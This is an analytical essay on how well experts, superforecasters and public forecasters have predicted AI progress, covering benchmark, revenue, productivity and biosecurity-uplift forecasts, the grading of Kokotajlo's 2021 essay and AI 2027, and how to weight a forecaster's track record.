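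Neither group did well. If we treat the four as yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. These scores understate both groups' accuracy, because the four results are the surprises among the resolved questions, which also included other indicators of AI progress. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of forty events should expect four of them to happen, and would score badly if judged only on those four.

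Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but only matched them overall, partly because they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate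 on climate. Many of the other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and everyone who gave those a low probability scored well.

The climate specialists look like the optimists the selection argument describes, and the AI specialists look more like insiders with better information. But the same optimism could have produced both results if AI happened to be the technology for which optimistic forecasts were more accurate. Four closely related questions are not enough evidence to rule this out.

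Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". These baselines did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that move slowly. "No change" can't have done well on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

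Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th if the scores follow a bell curve. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend. The adviser should therefore report her panel's median alongside the trend forecast.

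An overall score across many subjects can conceal opposite errors in different fields. The Metaculus crowd, for instance, has a strong record, but its questions cover everything from elections to epidemics. Anyone using that record to judge its AI forecasts would have to score the resolved AI questions separately, with benchmark questions apart from those about laws or company decisions.

### People who expected fast progress

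The tournament's forecasters were too cautious about AI benchmarks. The people who answered the AI 2025 survey, a year before its questions came due, had much bolder expectations. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

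Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the results. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so where the table gives two starting values, the second is from after the announcement.

| Quantity | Start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
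| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

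These forecasts have a good record on benchmarks. On four of the five, predicting no change would have missed by much more than the median forecast did. The exception is SWE-bench Verified, where repeating o3's 71.7% would have missed by 9 percentage points and the median forecast missed by 7.

That overshoot may be due as much to the test as to the forecasters. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were holding scores down, since other analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI's later audit found faults in about a sixth of the problems, so a perfect programmer would score about 84%, below the median forecast. Together, the models Epoch AI had run solved 87% of the problems, but some may have seen the expected solutions in training.

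The near-perfect matches also have caveats. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and an untested model might have scored higher. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. The 40.7% on FrontierMath predates the test's large correction in June 2026, so it comes from a version with many faulty problems.

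The benchmark forecast that missed by the most was for Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents forecast low scores because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high ones, so their error was not only about the technology.

Revenue was almost twice the median forecast of $16 billion. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure could explain roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest is growth that respondents didn't foresee, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year and many of them had expected it to double or triple. *AI 2027* came closer, predicting $18 billion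 for OpenAI alone. The actual figure was about $20 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as if respondents had answered 50% to each question. A fourth question, on persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped the category. A forecast of no change in public concern would have been much more accurate than the median forecast.

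The survey doesn't show whether respondents who expect human-level AI in 2030 are right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents who expected it later forecast benchmark scores about as well. The post suggests that, taken naively, the 2030 group's accuracy means that AI is on track for that date, but someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think those scores have little to do with replacing workers.

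The post also lists three of the project's own staff, who ranked 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. These are good results, but the post includes only staff who agreed to be named, so we can't tell how the staff did as a group. One participant scored her own forecasts publicly on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

### The speed-up that programmers expected

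Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI.

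METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to forecast the result, and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The forecasters had detailed information about the trial's design and the projects, and knew what share of the programmers had used AI tools before.

| Source | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | 38% less |
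| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The interval around the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time, so everyone was wrong to forecast less time. The programmers' forecast was the closest, but it still missed by 43 percentage points.

Their forecasts did distinguish long tasks from short ones, with a correlation of about 0.6 between the time they expected each task to take and the time it took. They misjudged only how AI would affect those times, and they barely changed their minds after using it for weeks. An adviser who asks experts how much AI has sped up their own work may therefore get confident answers that are wrong even about the direction of the effect.

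People who know about the trial may answer more carefully. In a survey METR (2026) published in May on how much value people get from AI, METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group. METR suspects they had its earlier finding in mind.

The sample of sixteen programmers was small and unusual. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could well speed up people who are starting something new or working on unfamiliar code. This limits what the trial can show about AI in general, but the forecasters knew what kind of projects these were, so it doesn't excuse their errors.

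METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect.

METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too small. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The experiment was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

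The experts' forecast of 38% may be more accurate for the tools of 2026 than for those of early 2025. That doesn't change their score, because they were forecasting a trial that ended in June 2025. But it is a reason to specify the month and the tools in the resolution criteria of any question about productivity.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Forecasts about biology, a subject close to the adviser's own, have been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Most participants thought AI would not outscore the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 had matched a team of top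 virologists. That falls short of beating the team, but the difference is small compared with an error of more than five years.

The laboratory trial came out the other way. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic steps in making a virus. It assigned them at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from the middle of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists:

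| Share completing all three steps | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded, as did four of the 77 in the AI group. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI helps a little. Most forecasts for the AI group were still much too high. A standard 95% interval for that group's success rate runs from about 1% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' 16%. For the internet group, the interval runs from about 2% to 15%, so the overall median forecast of 12% was reasonable, though a little high.

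The virologists did worst, although they know the most about laboratory work. They may have forgotten how hard that work is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues are cautious about the ranking because the groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. But when they resampled their data, superforecasters still had the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest in more than three-quarters of the samples.

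The two studies also show that a surprising benchmark result doesn't always change people's forecasts of its consequences. In the first study, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI then matched them. The institute later surveyed a different group for the second study, and their median was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader event. Nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but the second group evidently didn't treat the test result as a reason to multiply the risk by five. After learning the outcome of the laboratory trial, they lowered their median to 0.2%.

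### Early marks for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Few of the panel's forecasts can be checked yet, but its benchmark forecasts look too low so far. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the 2026 result therefore can't be lower than 33%, even if later models do worse on later sets of problems.

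These criteria matter because each set is small. A reader commented below the institute's post that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems. Before that, the four leading models had each solved one, and three different problems between them. Each problem counts for almost 7 percentage points, so a forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. The question also counts the best score by any model, and the best of many attempts on a short test will usually include some luck. A panellist who forecast only a typical leading model's score would therefore have gone too low. The experts did underestimate progress, but a jump from one problem to five is weak evidence of how much.

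Forecasts of AI's time horizon at 80% success began to look too low even sooner. On 8 May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the model's time horizon was 3.1 hours, already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year. The median expert had forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. At the long-run pace of a doubling every seven months, the time horizon would pass the experts' figure about a month after that result.

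Extrapolating the long-run trend would have missed as well, since it gave almost the same number as the experts. The question is about the longest time horizon achieved by the end of the year, so one exceptional model can determine the answer. A scorer should also check when each panellist answered, because anyone who replied in the last three days could have seen the new result.

### Errors by type of quantity

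Sorted by what people were forecasting, the errors form a rough pattern:

| Type of quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, three years ahead | Experts gave the results 24.6% on average, superforecasters 9.7% | All four occurred | Too low |
| Benchmark scores, one year ahead | AI 2025 survey, five benchmarks | Two almost exact, two higher, one lower | Mixed |
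| Benchmark scores, one year ahead | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | At least 33% | Too low |
| Revenue | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Productivity of programmers | 38–39% less time | 19% more time | Too high |
| Success of novices with AI in a laboratory | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |
| Adoption | 18% of American working hours by 2030 | Due in 2030 | Not yet known |

Developers can train a model until it passes a test, and everyone can see which tests developers care about. A programmer or laboratory novice who uses AI has to notice when it is wrong, which takes time or knowledge. This could explain why forecasters have underestimated how well AI does on tests and overestimated how much it helps people in practice. But each result on practical help comes from a single trial, and both trials used tools from 2025.

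Revenue is the closest the table has to a resolved forecast of adoption, and it grew faster than people expected. Customers may be getting more out of AI than the people in the two trials did, or they may be paying because they hope for future gains. A direct question about adoption would need a measure such as the share of new code contributions written by AI tools. METR put the share written by one such tool, Claude Code, at about 4% on the code-hosting site GitHub in early 2026.

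The adviser can't correct her panel's forecast with a single rule, because Amodei's claim covers both kinds of quantity. If Nobel-level research means solving clearly stated problems, as in mathematics, the benchmark record suggests her experts' probabilities are too low. If it means producing results that have to work in a laboratory, the two trials suggest they may be too high. She should ask the panel for a separate probability for each meaning.

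## How much a good track record proves

One of the adviser's experts tells her to listen to Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, because he has been right before. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting the next five years of AI, which many readers now consider remarkably accurate. Before she puts more trust in his newer forecasts because of it, she needs to know how many other people made forecasts, who graded his, and how well an informed person without special foresight would have done.

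### Luck, memory and generous marking

Suppose 200 people each make ten yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin. Of the 1,024 possible sets of ten answers, one is entirely right and ten have a single mistake, so each person has an 11/1,024 chance, about 1.1%, of getting at least nine right. Among 200 people, about two will do so on average, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 11/1,024)²⁰⁰ ≈ 88%

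If many people forecast by guessing, a journalist who looks for the most successful one will probably find someone with an excellent record and no skill. The same record would be much stronger evidence of skill if the journalist had picked that person before the questions resolved.

Even a record the adviser finds afterwards is some evidence of skill. Suppose ten of the 200 forecasters have real skill and get each question right 80% of the time, while the rest guess. Each skilled forecaster has a 38% chance of getting at least nine of ten questions right. On average, 3.8 skilled forecasters and 2.0 lucky guessers will do so, which means a forecaster with such a record has a 65% chance of being skilled. If only two of the 200 have skill, the chance is 26%. The adviser rarely knows how common skill is, but she can check how the forecaster did after becoming known. On the next ten questions,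 a lucky guesser will get about five right and a skilled forecaster about eight.

People also remember successes and forget failures, so a record that reaches her by word of mouth will consist mostly of hits. Some of those hits may have been easy. For example, *AI 2027* describes at length how companies train models to follow written rules, but AI Futures Project admits in its grading that this was already true at publication. Forecasters can keep easy hits from passing for foresight by stating in advance how difficult each task is. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) picks two tasks in each of five fields and gives AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one.

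Vaguely worded forecasts can be marked generously, especially when forecasters mark their own. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, had forecast that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard". It counted this as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on a web development leaderboard, though it conceded that this was not overall supremacy. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the ten forecasts from 2025. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses, 45% if they count as half, and 70% if they count as hits. The report gives a reason for each verdict and warns readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, which makes its self-grading easier to check than most.

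A track record can depend just as much on how unsettled forecasts are counted. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. Harris (2026), in *How did Leo do?*, had the language model Claude check the essay's main claims. A later scorecard, also called *Situational Awareness* (2026), found three of its predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Aschenbrenner's score is therefore three out of four if the last four are left out and three out of eight if they are included, and the three on track could still turn out wrong. The scorecard also states what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the standard later.

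### What Kokotajlo got right and wrong

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story. He wrote that anyone who held this against him should produce an equally detailed and more accurate story of their own from 2021.

The table compares some of his main predictions with what happened, drawing mostly on an interview in which he reviewed them with Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*:

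| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 2023, AI companies earn enough to recoup training costs within about a year | Correct, according to Collier |
| In 2025, developers care less about bigger models than about letting models work longer before answering | Largely correct |
| In 2026, AI assistants finally become useful for serious work | Correct, according to both |
| In 2024, the United States and China fight over chips with export controls | Correct, but the controls began in 2022 |
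| In 2025, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | An AI did well in 2022, against people who didn't know what it was |
| In 2024, new factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse |
| In 2024, excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Wrong |
| By 2026, AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into separate political territories | Mostly wrong |

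Some of Kokotajlo's predictions came true in a different way from the one he described. He thought developers would create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web-research problems. He deserves credit for predicting agents, though less than if he had also predicted how developers would train them. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. On propaganda, he accepts that he was probably wrong but thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed, which would make the prediction impossible to score.

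*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. The yearly figures add up to 19 fully correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong, although the printed totals for the last two are eight and six. By the yearly figures, the success rate is 54% counting only fully correct predictions and 80% including the ambiguous or partly correct ones. The fully correct share fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024, as expected for more distant years. Some of the predictions were hard to get wrong, such as "The hype is building".

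The grader, who had no part in writing the essay, spent about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who hadn't checked every prediction and didn't endorse every mark. The grader also had OpenAI's o3-mini mark the predictions for 2022 and 2023 on a scale from 0 to 2. Its marks differed from the human ones by 0.75 on average, partly because it couldn't search the web.

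People can disagree just as sharply about a single prediction. Kokotajlo had predicted that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. The grader listed this among his most impressive successes, but when Collier told him that companies had trained some bigger models that year, he agreed.

The essay also lacks a good baseline. Kokotajlo's average mark from the grader is much better than that of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. A fair comparison would use other people's forecasts from 2021 for the same years, but few people wrote anything as detailed. The scarcity of such forecasts does make it less likely that Kokotajlo is merely the luckiest of hundreds of scenario writers.

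### From one scenario to the next

In April 2025, Scott Alexander used the essay to recommend its sequel, a scenario he co-wrote. His *Introducing AI 2027* begins with the story of the 2021 essay and the sentence "He got it all right." He immediately qualifies this with three exceptions: the date of the chip controls, the date of the Diplomacy result, and propaganda. He doesn't mention the chip factories or the fading excitement, which the grader considered the two worst misses. He also says the essay came two years before ChatGPT, but the gap was about fifteen months. Alexander warns that the team doesn't expect to be as lucky again, but readers are more likely to remember the opening.

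Thane (2025), a reader deciding how much the essay should affect his view of *AI 2027*, asked Kokotajlo whether he had made unusually good predictions or had just paid attention to the right things before others did. Kokotajlo replied that the essay had seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him it seemed about right. In his experience, the best way to make good predictions is to notice the right things early and make simple extrapolations. This skill gives less of an advantage once thousands of people are watching the same trends.

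*AI 2027* is also a harder forecast than the 2021 essay. Its first two years continue existing trends, as the essay did, but then AI begins to improve itself and progress accelerates enormously. Kokotajlo told Thane that it would be a huge achievement if the scenario looked as accurate in 2029 as the essay did in 2025. When Collier asked how much the essay's success should move her towards believing him, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

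### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. For each measurable quantity, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, so that 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. AI Futures Project gives an overall pace of about 65%, but other figures in its two gradings of 2026 are quite different:

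| What the figure covers | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Average over categories of prediction | 58–66% |
| Mean of the 15 individual predictions | 75% |
| Median of the 15 individual predictions | 84% |
| Time horizon alone, against the published graph | 66% |
| Time horizon alone, against a corrected curve | 104% |
| Revised set of predictions, later in 2026 | 70–90% |

The averages differ mainly because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Suppose those seven were at 100% and the other eight, in four further categories, were all at 55%. The mean of the individual predictions would be 76%, but the mean of the five categories would be 64%, because computing power would count as only one category of five. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category average, even though it lowers their score, for the sensible reason that their uncertainty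 is mostly about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

The choice affects the forecast people take from the grading. In the scenario, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication. At 84% of the scenario's pace, this would take 25 months, until about May 2027. At 65%, it would take 32 months, until about December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves the date to mid-2028.

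There are two figures for time horizons because the original graph contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace predicted by the published curve, but slightly faster than predicted by the corrected curve, which the team's 2025 model should have produced. Someone testing the model can reasonably use the corrected curve, but scoring the published forecast requires the published curve, because forecasters who can correct their predictions after seeing the results will look better.

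The most disputed grade is for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. Second Thoughts, a blog that reviewed the scenario independently, pointed out that the team had graded uplift at only 17% and argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had risen roughly as fast as the team expected, but from a lower starting point than they had assumed in 2025. The choice of starting point can change the grade a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5, and the team later decided that it had risen from 1.0 to 1.25. Uplift would have covered 0.05 of the predicted 0.3 rise, or 17%, if measured from the published starting point, but 0.25, or 83%, if measured from the revised one.

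Lifland instead said in his reply that the figure meant progress was 17% slower than predicted, which would mean a pace of 83%. The two people who did the grading had therefore given readers incompatible explanations. *AI 2027* was wrong about the level of uplift in early 2025, and that error belongs in its record, but it isn't evidence that uplift grew at a sixth of the expected speed.

The team graded the scenario again in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and put the pace at 70 to 90%. The rise from 65% doesn't measure how much AI sped up, because the team also changed the list of predictions it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing-power predictions for late 2025. The dropped benchmark predictions included one of the worst misses, a forecast that the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%. The score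 reached 74.5%. The biggest remaining error was about how much the public cares about AI. The team now wonders whether it chose the wrong survey question, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. That may be right, but the team should save a better question for the next forecast and still count the old prediction as a miss.

The scenario's story is harder to grade than its numerical predictions. The team thinks the account of early 2026, when AI automates coding, was very accurate. It thinks the account of mid-2026 was less accurate, because China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects under government control. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted the scenario's description of models as "frequently updated", but one reader took this to mean retraining every day or week and gave it about a B. Another reader told AI Futures Project that nobody can grade a claim that a model is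 "aligned" (has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong.

Outsiders can also reach a harsher verdict by choosing different tests. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* concluded that AI agents were behind the scenario's schedule, although a commenter warned that OSWorld, a test of computer use, probably had serious grading problems.

### Public predictions for 2025

A round-up of many people's predictions avoids relying on one forecaster, but someone still has to choose which predictions to include. Taylor (2025), in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded twelve predictions about that year, including one of her own:

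| Forecaster | Prediction | Taylor's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | False in the relevant sense |
| Aidan McLau | A 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize Problem | False |
| Miles Brundage, policy researcher | AI will become dangerous enough in 2025 to cause a very serious incident | Likely false |
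| Gary Marcus, prominent sceptic | No system will do more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of the year | Correct |

Marcus's prediction was the only one of the twelve that Taylor marked fully correct. She marked one partly correct and the other ten false or mostly false. Nine of those ten expected too much of AI, and the tenth, her own, expected too little. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey, who all answered the same questions, made errors in both directions. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified but forecast only about half of AI companies' actual revenue. Someone who read only Taylor's list would conclude that people greatly overestimate AI. Taylor suggests that her sample leans this way because people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

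Some of the grades also go further than a single outcome can justify. McLau gave his forecast a probability of 60%, so he saw a 40% chance of being wrong. Taylor marked Amodei's forecast false because she thinks the number of lines of code is an irrelevant measure, but a grader who took his words literally would first have to determine whose code he meant. Marcus was right, but "AI won't manage this by December" is often a safe forecast. To learn whether he forecasts better than the "no change" baseline, the adviser would need to see his forecasts about things that did change.

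### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky

A record can mislead in the other direction when a critic compiles it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that advanced AI will very probably kill everyone. In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that many people were giving this view too much weight because of Yudkowsky's reputation, even though Yudkowsky's record of dramatic predictions was mixed at best.

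Garfinkel's clearest examples were old. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also cited Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky argued that one small project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world without much computing power. Garfinkel thought the following years were evidence against this.

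Critics of the essay objected that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the earliest predictions and had since changed his mind, and that Garfinkel had selected failures. They also pointed out that Yudkowsky had taken the dangers of AI seriously long before most researchers did. His age is a good reason to give less weight to the predictions from 1999 and 2001. It doesn't apply to the 2008 debate, but that debate never produced precise questions, so its result depends heavily on who is judging.

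The selection matters less than it may seem, because Garfinkel was answering people who already trusted Yudkowsky. A few confident failures show that Yudkowsky's confidence alone isn't a reason to believe him, but they can't show that he is less accurate than other people who write about AI risk. That would require comparing all his forecasts with what others expected at the same time. Even a complete record wouldn't settle whether his arguments about extinction are sound, because a person with a poor record can still make a sound argument.

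### Turning a record into a weight

When two forecasters have given probabilities for the same events, the adviser can calculate how far the results should move her from one towards the other. She starts with odds that express how much she trusts A compared with B. After each result, she updates them:

new odds = old odds × (A's probability of what happened ÷ B's probability of what happened)

On the four AI results from the 2022 tournament, the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' multiply to about 65. A reader who trusted the two groups equally before the results would now give the experts 98% of the weight.

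This multiplication treats the four results as independent, which implies that the superforecasters gave all four together a 1 in 32,000 chance and the experts 1 in 500. Probably few of them would have accepted those figures, because a forecaster who learned that language models had become much better at competition mathematics would also have raised the probability of an Olympiad gold medal. If unexpectedly fast progress in reasoning produced all four results, that surprise should count only once. The typical ratio for a single result is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8.

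Suppose the experts now give a new benchmark result a 40% chance and the superforecasters give it 10%:

| Odds in favour of the experts | Weight on the experts | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1, before the results | 50% | 25% |
| 2.8 to 1, one surprise | 74% | 32% |
| 65 to 1, four independent results | 98% | 40% |

The true ratio is probably between those in the last two rows but closer to 2.8, so her starting odds still matter. If she had trusted the superforecasters three times as much as the experts because of their record on other subjects, a ratio of 2.8 would lead her to trust the two groups about equally, while a ratio of 65 would leave the superforecasters with only 4% of the weight.

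A fair comparison of the experts and the superforecasters also has to include predicted AI advances that didn't happen. For the four results, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. At those probabilities, each event that happens multiplies the odds that the experts are the better forecasters by 2.5. Each event that doesn't happen lowers those odds by only about a sixth, because the experts gave "no" a probability of 75.4% and the superforecasters gave it 90.3%. It therefore takes about five independent events that don't happen to cancel one that does. A list that contains only surprises will make the bolder group look better than it is. Even a complete score on AI benchmarks would be no reason to prefer the experts on the cost of hydrogen, which they forecast less accurately than the superforecasters.

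Kokotajlo's essay gives no probabilities, so the adviser can't calculate his ratio, but she can compare his forecasts with what other people expected. He did far better than people who thought in 2021 that chatbots would remain a curiosity, and she should trust him much more than them on similar questions. His ratio against the insiders who told him the essay seemed about right may be close to 1.

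The same problem limits what she can learn from the early grades of *AI 2027*. Taylor quotes Matthew Barnett, who doubts that American economic growth will exceed 15% in any year before 2030 but expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029. If the scenario stays on schedule in 2026, Barnett will have been right too, so the result will hardly help her choose between the two forecasts. Second Thoughts argued that believers in explosive progress and people who expect a messier path don't differ much in their predictions until AI is very strong. Lifland replied that there will be evidence before then, but people will have to look carefully for it. The adviser can therefore take rapid AI progress seriously because of Kokotajlo's record, but the record gives her little reason to prefer his view of what follows to Barnett's.

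## Testing forecasts whose outcome is years away

Amodei's forecast can be checked in January 2028, but the ministry's research programme runs for ten years. The adviser may also have to judge whether AI will do most laboratory research by 2036, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe this century. She has to give her advice long before anyone can score those forecasts. A forecaster's good record on questions that resolve within a year or two would help her only if skill on those questions carries over to distant ones.

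### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked for both short-term and long-term forecasts, and participants disagreed widely about the distant future. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. When the institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their beliefs about various risks by 2100, all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the accuracy results gave the adviser little reason to lean towards either view.

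The researchers found no sign that forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions held different beliefs about 2100. They couldn't test whether short-run skill carries over to forecasts for 2100, because no one yet knows how accurate those forecasts are. The scores therefore give the adviser no reason to prefer the experts' view of 2100 to the superforecasters', or the reverse.

The correlations may be close to zero partly because people who disagreed about 2100 agreed about the next few years. A commenter under the institute's announcement quotes its finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. People who make the same short-run forecasts get the same scores, whatever they think about 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential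 risk* that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when there is little danger of being proved wrong. But someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100.

Thirty-eight questions also measure each person's skill only roughly, and this noise makes correlations look smaller. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would show up as about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25), which a study of 169 people has only about an even chance of detecting. All the resolved questions came due within three years, so they don't measure skill at forecasting further ahead.

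More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. They cover the arrival of advanced AI, American spending on computer research, employment in rich countries, the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services, global temperature, and the use of nuclear weapons. The institute will then be able to test directly whether the people who did well over three years also did well over eight. It plans to repeat the comparison with questions due in 2050. Neither comparison will show whether forecasting skill lasts until 2100.

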